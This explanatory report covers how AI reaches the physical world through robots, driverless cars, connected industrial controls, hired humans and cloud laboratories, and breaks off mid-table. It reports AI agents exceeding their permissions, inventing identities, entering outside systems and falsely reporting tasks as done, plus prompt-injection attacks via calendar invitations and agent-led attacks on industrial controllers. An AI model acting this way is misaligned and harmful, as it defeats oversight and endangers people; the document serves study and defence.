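Workplace records show how robots injured people before general AI models began to control robots. In the United States, employers covered by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, must report any injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015–2022.

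| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

The reports include about ten accidents a year, which is few for a country with hundreds of thousands of industrial robots. But they leave out less severe injuries and most workplaces in states that run their own safety programmes. They also don't include how many hours the robots worked, so an injury rate can't be calculated from them.

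Deaths are rarer still. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 over 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them, and in 78% the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Many of the victims were doing maintenance, which often means going inside the fence that normally keeps people out.

Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American areas with more and less exposure to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. This contrasts with reports, cited by Perlo and colleagues, that injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots.

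These studies mostly describe conventional machines that repeat programmed movements behind barriers. Their injury counts are low partly because machinery law has worked and partly because people are kept away from the machines. A general-purpose robot in a kitchen would not repeat fixed movements or work behind a barrier, so those counts can't show that it would be safe.

### What driverless taxis show

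Driverless taxis provide the best data on AI moving a heavy machine among the public. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres per hour has about 190,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 2,000 times as much as the walking 70 kg humanoid. If a body alone made AI unacceptably dangerous, these cars should have a very poor safety record.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with no human driver on board in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares the taxis' crash rates with those of human-driven vehicles in the same areas, adjusted for the kinds of road the taxis used.

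| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% lower |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% lower |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower |

Waymo's later figures, for 96 million miles up to June 2025, showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury.

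The researchers work for Waymo, though the company publishes its data and others can check much of the analysis. The serious-injury figure in the 56.7-million-mile study is based on only a few crashes. The taxis also drove in cities with little snow, and the comparison left out freeways. Deaths are too rare to assess over that distance. The American rate is about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even a company with no deaths would need roughly 240 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

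Crash rates can also miss a fault that every car shares. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct software that had let some of them pass stopped school buses. Nobody had been hurt, so the fault barely affected the injury figures, although it could have led to a car hitting a child.

Waymo's results show that a heavy machine controlled by AI can injure fewer people than the human-controlled machines it replaces. They don't show that a general model would be safe in a humanoid, because Waymo's system does one job, on mapped roads with written traffic rules, and the company introduced it city by city after years of testing. To compare self-driving cars with human drivers, regulators need counts of miles and injuries and a fair comparison group. Since 2021 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. American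 law has no equivalent requirement for household robots, and a comparison group for a task like tidying a kitchen would be hard to define.

Reporting also depends on companies being honest. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

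### Failures of the model, the machine and the combination

The Cruise accident is hard to blame on either the software or the car alone. Pulling over after a side impact is usually sensible, and the motor and steering carried out the software's commands. The manoeuvre became dangerous because the software was no longer tracking the person under the car.

One way to locate a failure is to replace either the model or the robot and keep the other. If a model approves taking away someone's wheelchair even when no robot is connected, replacing the robot won't help. The model's developer has to fix the problem, and the fix can reach every product built on the model. If a two-legged robot collapses when its battery fails, whatever software controls it, the fault is in the machine and its maker has to address it.

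Other failures arise only when a model and a robot are combined. Anthropic's Project Fetch (2025) provided a harmless example. Eight employees without robotics experience split into two teams to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That team finished seven of eight tasks, against six for the other, and was about twice as fast on the tasks both completed. The team with Claude also told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The command was valid and the robot followed it correctly, but an organiser had to catch the robot to prevent a collision.

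Timing errors can have the same effect. Hansen and Xu tested how precisely Gemini Robotics ER 2 locates events in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. On average it was 0.96 seconds off. That error is trivial in a video caption, but a robot that stopped pouring that late would pour an extra 48 millilitres of hot coffee at a flow of 50 millilitres per second.

A change of body can create new failures too. Parada reports that Google's On-Device 2 model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. That may be enough to learn a task, but 200 random examples would have an 82% chance of missing a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. Google DeepMind (2026) warns that its on-device model has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those it was trained on or to control robots with many joints. The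 company also says it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot.

This is good evidence for testing the finished robot as well as the model, because neither testing the model on text nor inspecting the motors would catch such failures. A new certification scheme or existing machinery law could require such tests, but the results would apply only to the combination of model and hardware tested. They would not cover a new model on the same arm and brakes.

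## AI agents that act through connected devices and control systems

A robot's maker can test the model and the machine together, but nobody does this for most of the boilers and pumps that AI agents control over the internet, because the equipment's maker doesn't know which agents its customers will connect. Controlling such equipment is also the most direct way for software to have a physical effect. The equipment is already in place and accepts commands, so an agent needs only permission to send them, or a way to send them without permission.

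### One command and four places to check it

Suppose a water company gives an agent access to its pumps, and an engineer asks the agent to fill a storage tank before the evening peak. The agent turns the request into a structured command, such as "start pump 2 at 80% speed", and sends it to an API, along with a digital key that identifies the company's account. The API passes the command to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors many times a second and runs a fixed program. The PLC then signals the pump's motor to start.

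| Stage | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model refuses a dangerous request, or a person confirms the command | Hidden text that manipulates the model, or a person who approves without reading |
| API | The key allows only certain actions, values and times | A harmful command that arrives with a valid key |
| Controller | The program stops the pump when the tank is full or the pressure is too high | An attacker who rewrites the program |
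| Actuator | A relief valve or thermal cut-out works without software | Harm that involves no unusual pressure or heat |

Unlike checks at the agent and the API, which depend on who is sending a command and why, a controller's limits depend on the state of the tank, so they work equally well against a hacker's attack and an agent's mistake. These limits are especially important because many older industrial controllers accept commands from any device on their network without a password. Their designers assumed that only trusted machines would ever be connected.

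An agent's own report is a poor way to check what it did. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when 20 researchers tried to break AI agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. Some agents followed orders from people who weren't their owners, and in several cases agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't. The agents had no physical equipment to control, and the team had deliberately left out some recommended security measures. Even so, a water company that lets an agent operate a valve would be wise to confirm the valve's position with a sensor instead of relying on the agent's report.

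### The calendar-invitation study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that a stranger could operate devices in someone's home through the owner's AI assistant. They tested Google's Gemini web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The attacks used text hidden in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, which the assistants read while handling ordinary requests.

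The team demonstrated 14 attacks, using only its own accounts so that nobody else was affected. Three had physical effects in a flat, where the assistant opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned the lights on and off. An attacker needed little more than the victim's email address.

Nassi and colleagues scored each attack on its likelihood and impact, and rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse. They rated opening the windows "critical", the top category, and noted that a burglar could then get in. They rated the attacks on the boiler and the lights "high", although they judged the direct physical effect negligible.

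Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. Before the study came out, the company added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and software that looks for hidden instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in a statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

Nassi and colleagues judged, without running a second round of tests, that a combination of defences would reduce the risk from the windows to "medium" and from the boiler and lights to "low". Their likelihood score is the average of six factors, such as expertise and preparation time, each rated from 0 to 3. With the defences in place, the ratings for the windows add up to 7, for an average of 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack is no longer "unlikely". If an attacker could prepare in under a month instead of several months,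 the total would rise by one point and the windows would be a high risk again.

The researchers also recommended a countdown with a cancel button before an action, and a button to reverse it afterwards. Reversal works well for lights. If an agent had opened the windows, the button would close them, but it wouldn't undo a burglary that took place while they were open.

### From Stuxnet to AI agents

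Software could wreck industrial machinery long before AI agents existed. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The worm altered the programs on Siemens S7 controllers, a family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) still in wide use.

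Attacks like Stuxnet also used to take a lot of skill. The security company Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people had needed about six months to develop the worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. If AI agents can supply some of that skill, many more people could attempt a similar attack.

Laboratory tests suggest that AI agents are quickly acquiring industrial-security skills. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an agent that ranked in the top ten against human teams from around the world in a 48-hour contest on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes. The contest involved analysing malicious software and network traffic, which is useful preparation for an attack but requires much less than controlling physical equipment such as a pump.

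The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more direct test called Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best models released up to February 2026 completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. AISI then tried an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts of the test. A newer version of the same model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

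The simulated network had no active defences, and the agents started with access to it. A real attacker would have to get in first and might set off an alarm. The change between versions still matters to regulators, because a test of the earlier version would have missed the ability.

Other tests have used physical equipment. Anthropic reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, though its researchers had first built tools to help Claude act on the network. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, September 2026) reported that Claude could also help attackers plan attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that water utilities use.

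*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports the fastest result. AI agents met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory at the consulting firm Booz Allen. Starting from a compromised device at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They found alternatives when blocked, and they moved physical equipment. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but moving equipment is a stronger demonstration than solving a simulated puzzle.

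### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks on record have been less dramatic. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The industrial-security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, and its report *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that linked the office computers to the utility's industrial equipment. The attacker hadn't set out to find such equipment, but Claude identified the server as an important target and researched its manuals.

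Claude then ran an automated attempt to guess the server's password. It failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the industrial network. Dragos concluded that AI had made industrial systems easier for intruders to notice and had cut days or weeks of programming to hours, but had not given intruders any new ability to attack industrial equipment. Dragos had not yet seen autonomous AI disrupt infrastructure in a real case.

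In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity, energy and environmental protection agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers. Unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts that looked like legitimate monitoring tools. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies' view that the activity was "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance" to prepare for later disruption. AI-written scripts involve less automation than the agents in Booz Allen's laboratory, because a person may still choose the target and run the script.

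An agent can also cause trouble without a malicious user, by accessing systems outside its assignment. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems during security tests, and OpenAI had reported a similar break-in days earlier.

### The rules for devices, operators and AI systems

The European Union regulates this route mainly through cybersecurity law. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to notify authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From December 11, 2027, they must also sell products with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that normally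 lasts at least five years.

The Act lists smart door locks and general-purpose smart-home assistants among its "important" products. Their makers need an outside assessment unless they follow harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent. Industrial PLCs aren't on the list, so the maker of a waterworks controller can do its own assessment, although a flaw in that controller could affect far more people than a flaw in a door lock.

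In the calendar attacks, the command to open the windows came through the owner's own account, so a window motor that met every requirement of the Act could still have carried it out. The weakness was in the assistant. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That probably includes a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, in which case the assistant's maker would have to deal with it.

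The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on network security, separately requires operators in sectors such as energy, transport and drinking water to manage the risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. It places no duties on households and generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover, though some essential services are covered whatever their size.

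The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI that a provider intends as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that a water company buys to keep pressure within safe limits would probably qualify, but a general coding agent that a hacker uses against the same company would not, because its provider didn't intend it as a safety component. The relevant duties for the coding agent fall on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists cyberattacks among the risks to consider.

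### Whether this is ordinary cybersecurity

A security engineer could reasonably argue that none of this needs special rules for AI, and that governments should enforce the cybersecurity rules they already have. The Monterrey attacker used well-known techniques, and a password stopped the attempt to go further. The American agencies advised owners of Siemens controllers to keep them off the public internet, install updates and monitor their networks, which was good advice before AI agents existed. A controller that isn't connected to the internet is as hard for a program to reach from outside as it is for a person.

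AI agents change who can attempt an attack and how often. The Monterrey attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude made up for it. Greig quotes Brian Proctor, head of the security-testing company Frenos: "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time". If "several weeks" in the laboratory's estimate for the model water plant means three 40-hour weeks, a team could reconstruct 40 attacks in the time that one used to take. That raises the number of attempts, N, in the formula for expected harm, even if each attempt's chance of success stays the same. The chance might fall, since beginners with an AI tool may choose poor targets, but it would have to fall to a fortieth of its earlier level to cancel the increase.

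Speed also weakens some ordinary defences. A security team that reviews alerts once an hour could easily miss an intruder who reaches the control network in 16 minutes. Owners also can't disconnect equipment they don't know is exposed. Proctor notes that, according to the advisory, most PLC users don't know about the exposure because an outside supplier introduced it.

AI helps defenders as well. The attacks on the model water plant were an exercise in studying an adversary's methods, and experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) expect AI to help protect systems that have been hard to secure. This makes it hard to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The objection is still right about the remedies, because passwords, separate networks and monitoring remain the best protection against intruders.

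Those remedies are less suited to an agent that already has permission to act. The hidden text in the calendar study exploited the owner's access, but an agent may also misuse its access without outside manipulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, without being told to. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

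A water company can't count on a person to review every command sent to a pump. It can instead set limits in the controller that no agent has permission to change, and fit a relief valve in case the controller fails. This is standard practice in well-run plants. But industrial controllers often stay in service for decades, and the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements won't apply to equipment placed on the market before December 11, 2027, unless someone substantially modifies it.

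## AI agents that pay people to act for them

An agent that controls connected devices can only do what those devices were built to do. It can't collect a parcel or look through a shop window by calling an API, but it can hire a person to do so. The website RentAHuman opened for that purpose in February 2026.

### How an agent hires a person

The agent first needs an account. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* describes software that connects agents to the site, and lets an agent either register itself or link to a human operator's account. Hiring then goes as follows:

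1. The agent posts a task through the site's API, with the place, the pay and the proof it wants, such as a photograph.
2. People apply, and the agent or its user picks one.
3. The agent pays into escrow, which means that the site holds the money until the customer approves the work. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* lists bank cards and a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar as ways to pay.
4. The worker does the job and sends the proof.
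5. The agent checks the proof and releases the money.

No human on the hiring side has to take part. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, payment goes out automatically once the agent's logic confirms the task succeeded.

In early December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claimed more than 787,000 profiles, which together listed over 100 countries. These are people who signed up, and the site gives no comparable figure for people it has paid. Y Combinator, an investor in the company, lists three staff in its profile, *RentAHuman*. The profile describes work that includes an AI-managed laundromat and recordings of household chores for training robots.

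### What the first 303 postings asked for

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20, about two weeks after the launch. Posters used the ordinary website for 204 of them and automated channels for the other 99. Of those 99, 52 were posted with an API key and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools.

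A task posted through an automated channel doesn't necessarily come from an autonomous agent, because a person can write a short script that posts tasks, or approve each step an agent takes. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation and found one account that posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. The instructions in some postings were to send results to 127.0.0.1, an address that every computer uses for itself. A worker who followed them would have sent the results to their own machine, so probably nobody had read the instructions. These signs suggest software, but either an agent or a script could have produced them. An agent can also be mistaken for a person, because one that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor. Workers had even less information, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that used automated channels.

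The two researchers separately judged whether each posting was a security concern. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That seems too high. They disagreed on 24 postings, so they agreed on 92%. They eventually counted about one posting in six as abusive, and two people who each flagged a sixth of the postings at random would agree on 72% of them. Kappa would then be (0.92 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.7, which is still reasonable for judgements of this kind.

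Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abuse into six kinds:

| Kind of abuse | Postings | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email and phone accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier and keep the GPS data |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account (500 places) |
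| Getting round login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The study's summary gives a median price of $25 per worker for these abuses, but that is the median for all postings, including harmless ones. The six kinds add up to only 35 postings, although the study counts 51 abusive postings elsewhere, so at least 16 have no category.

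Some of the 35 flagged postings look innocent. In seven of the 12 reconnaissance postings, the task was to call a public library and confirm its opening hours. The researchers also flagged a posting for a delivery to a particular man in Barcelona at an exact time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what appears to be the same posting, in which an agent sought someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi. In a more worrying posting, the task was to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face.

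Fewer than one posting in ten required anyone to be in a particular place, so most of the abuse had little to do with physical effects. For example, a person hired to open email accounts gives an agent extra identities, which is a problem for Google's fraud team more than for a safety inspector.

Mehta and Deshkumar then tried seven simple screening rules, based on signs such as shared passwords, requests to move to WhatsApp or Telegram, and low-paid tasks with hundreds of places. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, 51 of which were abusive. That near-perfect score is partly a result of the method, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same postings, and confirmed two borderline cases as abusive after the rules had flagged them. A poster who knew the rules could also reword a request to avoid them. But the rules cost almost nothing to run, and the site seemed to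 have no screening at the time, since requests for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for their full term.

About 2.4% of the places offered in the study's postings were filled (295 of 12,049), though one of the study's own tables puts the rate at 0.8%. The study wrongly describes 97.4% of postings as filled or partly filled, because it divides the 295 filled places by the 303 postings. Applicants weren't scarce, since even the lower of the study's two totals for applications (about 30,000 and about 51,000) is more than two per place.

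Paying strangers to carry out online abuse is also much older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from 2011 and 2012 that found roughly 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as bulk account creation. The share on RentAHuman was about 17%, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of abuse. But a program can now recruit, brief and pay the workers itself, and the workers can't tell whether they are dealing with a program or a person.

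### Flowers, flyers and a lobster

Reporters who tried the site found little real work. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers of Wired offered his time at $5 an hour and heard from no agents. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He later took a taxi to collect flyers to put up for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting place during the ride and the flyers weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task had been an advertisement for an AI start-up.

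Even the successes needed a lot of human help. Wilkins, in a sceptical article for Futurism, describes an agent that hired a man in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, for $270 to release a lobster into the sea. The agent publicly scolded him for sending photographs when it had asked for video. But it couldn't see photographs or video, and its anonymous operators had told it what the pictures showed. The man complained that he hadn't been paid, while the operators said they had sent the money.

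Escrow didn't protect workers much either. One of the two researchers applied for a posting that asked people to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The poster gained a follower but never accepted the application, so no payment was due. Of the 37 tasks that the site listed as completed, 35 had no filled places.

### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the Butter-Bench robot test, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market as an experiment. The company put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. Luna interviewed, hired and managed regular employees, but Andon Labs was their legal employer. Unlike most people who take a task on RentAHuman, the staff knew which company owed them wages.

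*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's policy but forgot it and had to be reminded. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna had given repeated warnings and only recommended the dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. The headlines about an AI firing someone were therefore only partly right. The memory lapse is the more useful finding for safety, because a manager that forgets a lateness rule could also forget a rule about ladders or blocked fire exits, and the staff may not think to remind it.

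KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) reports that the dismissal alarmed some advocates, who foresee an age of "robo-bosses". Surveillance is one reason to worry. A manager with no body can't notice an empty till in person, so it depends on clock-in times, messages or cameras, and has to record more as it manages more. The EU's AI Act already classifies AI managers like this as high-risk because of the decisions they make about people, and a robot foreman would be classified the same way.

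As a business, the shop is weak evidence that agents can run a workplace. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose in it beyond marketing for Andon Labs. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a September report by SFGate, says the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. It also reports that an AI-run vending machine Andon Labs had helped set up went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away all its stock.

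### Crimes through people who don't know

Luna's staff knew who employed them and what their work was for. Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, is concerned with workers who know neither. An agent could divide a crime into tasks that are each legal and give them to different people. Each person would know only their own part, like the specialists in a heist film where only the planner knows the whole scheme.

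JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives an example in which an AI agent hires three workers. One notes when someone leaves a building each morning, another photographs an address that the same person visits, and the third records which car is parked outside a third address at night. No worker follows the victim, but whoever instructed the agent ends up with a map of the victim's day.

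Krook sets out three main scenarios:

- A user asks for something legal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. Told to "make me lots of money", for instance, it sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and hold the meetings.
- Nobody can identify the user, so nobody can establish what the user wanted.
- A user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people in turn, which spreads responsibility across many hands.

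The law has dealt with unwitting helpers for centuries. In *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. He was guilty of murder, but she was innocent because she didn't know about the poison. Lawyers call such a person an innocent agent and treat whoever set events in motion as the one who committed the crime. US federal law and the German criminal code have similar rules. A user who deliberately has an AI agent hire unwitting workers to commit a crime is therefore guilty in place of the workers. Using software to hire them doesn't change this, because the law treats the software as a tool. Krook accepts that this case is straightforward.

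If an agent pays workers to carry out a crime that its user didn't intend, perhaps nobody is guilty. Software can't have a guilty mind, the developer may not have foreseen the crime, and the workers didn't know about it. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. An agent could plausibly exceed its instructions, as some did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

Krook measures the gap by assessing the liability of four parties (user, AI agent, developer and worker) in five scenarios. The two extra scenarios are a user who sets out to commit a crime and a group of users who share an agent. Of the 20 results, one is clear liability, ten depend on what the party knew or intended, and nine are no liability. This count makes the gap look bigger than it is, because five of the nine no-liability results are for the AI agent, which can't be guilty in any scenario, and a victim can get justice without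 all four parties being guilty.

In English law, the Serious Crime Act 2007 also makes it an offence to assist or encourage a crime, either intentionally or believing that it will happen, even if nobody commits it. This is broader than Krook's account, in which people who help with a planned crime generally escape liability if it never happens. Some offences don't require intent at all. Under British health and safety law, a business must protect people who aren't its employees from the risks of its work, as far as is reasonably practicable. If a company's AI agent sent a hired stranger onto an unsafe roof, the company could face prosecution even if no one at the company had intended or foreseen this.

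Krook relies on a 1985 ruling that made accomplices guilty of a further crime if they had foreseen it as a possibility, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016 and held that foresight is only evidence of intent. So someone who uses an agent to arrange a burglary, knowing that a recruit might turn violent, isn't automatically guilty of the violence as an accomplice. This makes the gap Krook describes somewhat wider.

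When an agent's user is unknown, the problem is mostly for investigators, who have to identify the user. The JURIST commentary found that RentAHuman settled payments by card and bank transfer, which leave the payer's name on record at a bank. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to trace.

Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability, under which users and workers could be found guilty without proof of intent or carelessness where a risk is common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an AI model's safeguards would be a separate crime. Developers would be strictly liable for systemic risks to society, and courts could infer a company's recklessness from how it tests and releases products. Krook rejects punishing the AI itself, partly because a user could open a new chat.

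Strict liability makes some sense for users, who choose to let an agent use a payment card on its own. It seems unfair for workers, because someone who gets $10 to photograph a street can't find out what the photograph is for. Existing law covers workers who know the purpose of the job. Krook's milder suggestion, a duty to make checks before accepting a plainly suspicious job, would cover those who don't know but should suspect something is wrong.

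These proposals leave out the marketplace, although it has access to every posting, holds the money and can detect when one account orders three errands about the same person. It can also turn people away, as the JURIST author found when signing up from Iran, where the site refused to offer paid tasks. A company that can filter workers by country can also filter postings by content, so a marketplace is well suited to a rule based on access.

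### What a hired person adds, and at what price

A hired person can do things that no connected device can, such as enter a building, sign for a parcel, notice that food smells off or show an identity card. Nobody has to install anything first, and hiring people greatly widens the range of physical effects an agent can have.

Hiring people does little to increase the number of physical actions an AI agent can take. At the median price of $25, a thousand errands would cost $25,000, while a thousand commands to a smart lock cost next to nothing. People are also slow. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco that drew 30 applicants and was still undone after two days, whereas the agents in Booz Allen's laboratory took 16 minutes to reach a control network. And an agent that can't inspect the result has to rely on a photograph, which a dishonest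 worker can fake.

Human judgement may be a weaker barrier than it looks. The request for help with one-time passcodes attracted 79 applicants. Another 72 applied for an impersonation job. Its poster asked for "discretion and confidentiality at all times" in a related posting. Applying is easy, though, and some of those people might have backed out once they learned more. Nobody has measured how many would go through with such a job, or how many would call the police.

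Cost and delay matter least when a harm needs only a few errands and the person behind it can wait. The surveillance in the JURIST example would take three workers and cost $75 at the median price. A plan that needs hundreds of people to act at the same time would be expensive, and someone would probably ask what it was for.

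## AI agents that run experiments in remote laboratories

Some physical work is too exact and repetitive for a hired stranger, such as measuring a few millionths of a litre of liquid into hundreds of tiny wells. Cloud laboratories sell such work over the internet. Robots in the laboratory carry it out, but an AI model in another country may decide what they do.

### From an account to a set of results

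An AI agent can submit a protocol to a remote laboratory and read the results, but using the laboratory also involves other steps. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, explain that a customer first opens an account with personal details, a company or university affiliation, and a way to pay. The customer then sends in samples, orders them from another company or uses the laboratory's own stock. Data often arrives while the robots are still working, so the customer can adjust the experiment as it runs. The laboratory may also ship products back.

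The hard part for an agent is opening an account. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a sceptical article on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only a handful of laboratories that sell this service to outsiders, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks, and says Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each laboratory has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff go through the plan with a new customer and ask what the experiment is for. These steps make it harder for an agent with a payment card to order an experiment than to post an errand on RentAHuman.

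A 2025 article by RAND, a research organisation, listed 15 organisations with cloud laboratories worldwide, but said most seemed to be private companies' internal platforms. Laboratories vary in how they check customers. Two RAND researchers argued in 2024 that cloud laboratories should adopt standard biosecurity measures. Brockmann and colleagues report that at least some now screen the types of experiment customers request. They doubt that a laboratory could always verify a customer's affiliation, and expect such checks to hinder a small group more than a government, which could use a real university as cover.

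Access may also get easier. A bill in the US Congress would have the National Science Foundation set up a national network of cloud laboratories, partly to produce data for training AI models, according to *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology.

### What GPT-5 did at Ginkgo

The best-known example of an AI model directing a cloud laboratory is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo on cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, salts, energy sources and the contents of broken-open cells, which avoids growing living cells for each protein. GPT-5's task was to find mixtures that made a fluorescent test protein more cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 5, 2026) reports that the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and that the cost fell to 40% below the previous best.

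*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports that the cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram. In each of six rounds, GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Ginkgo's software turned the designs into instructions, and robotic arms passed the plates between instruments that filled, incubated and measured them. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round. The project took six months.

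| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the mixtures and interpreting the results | GPT-5 |
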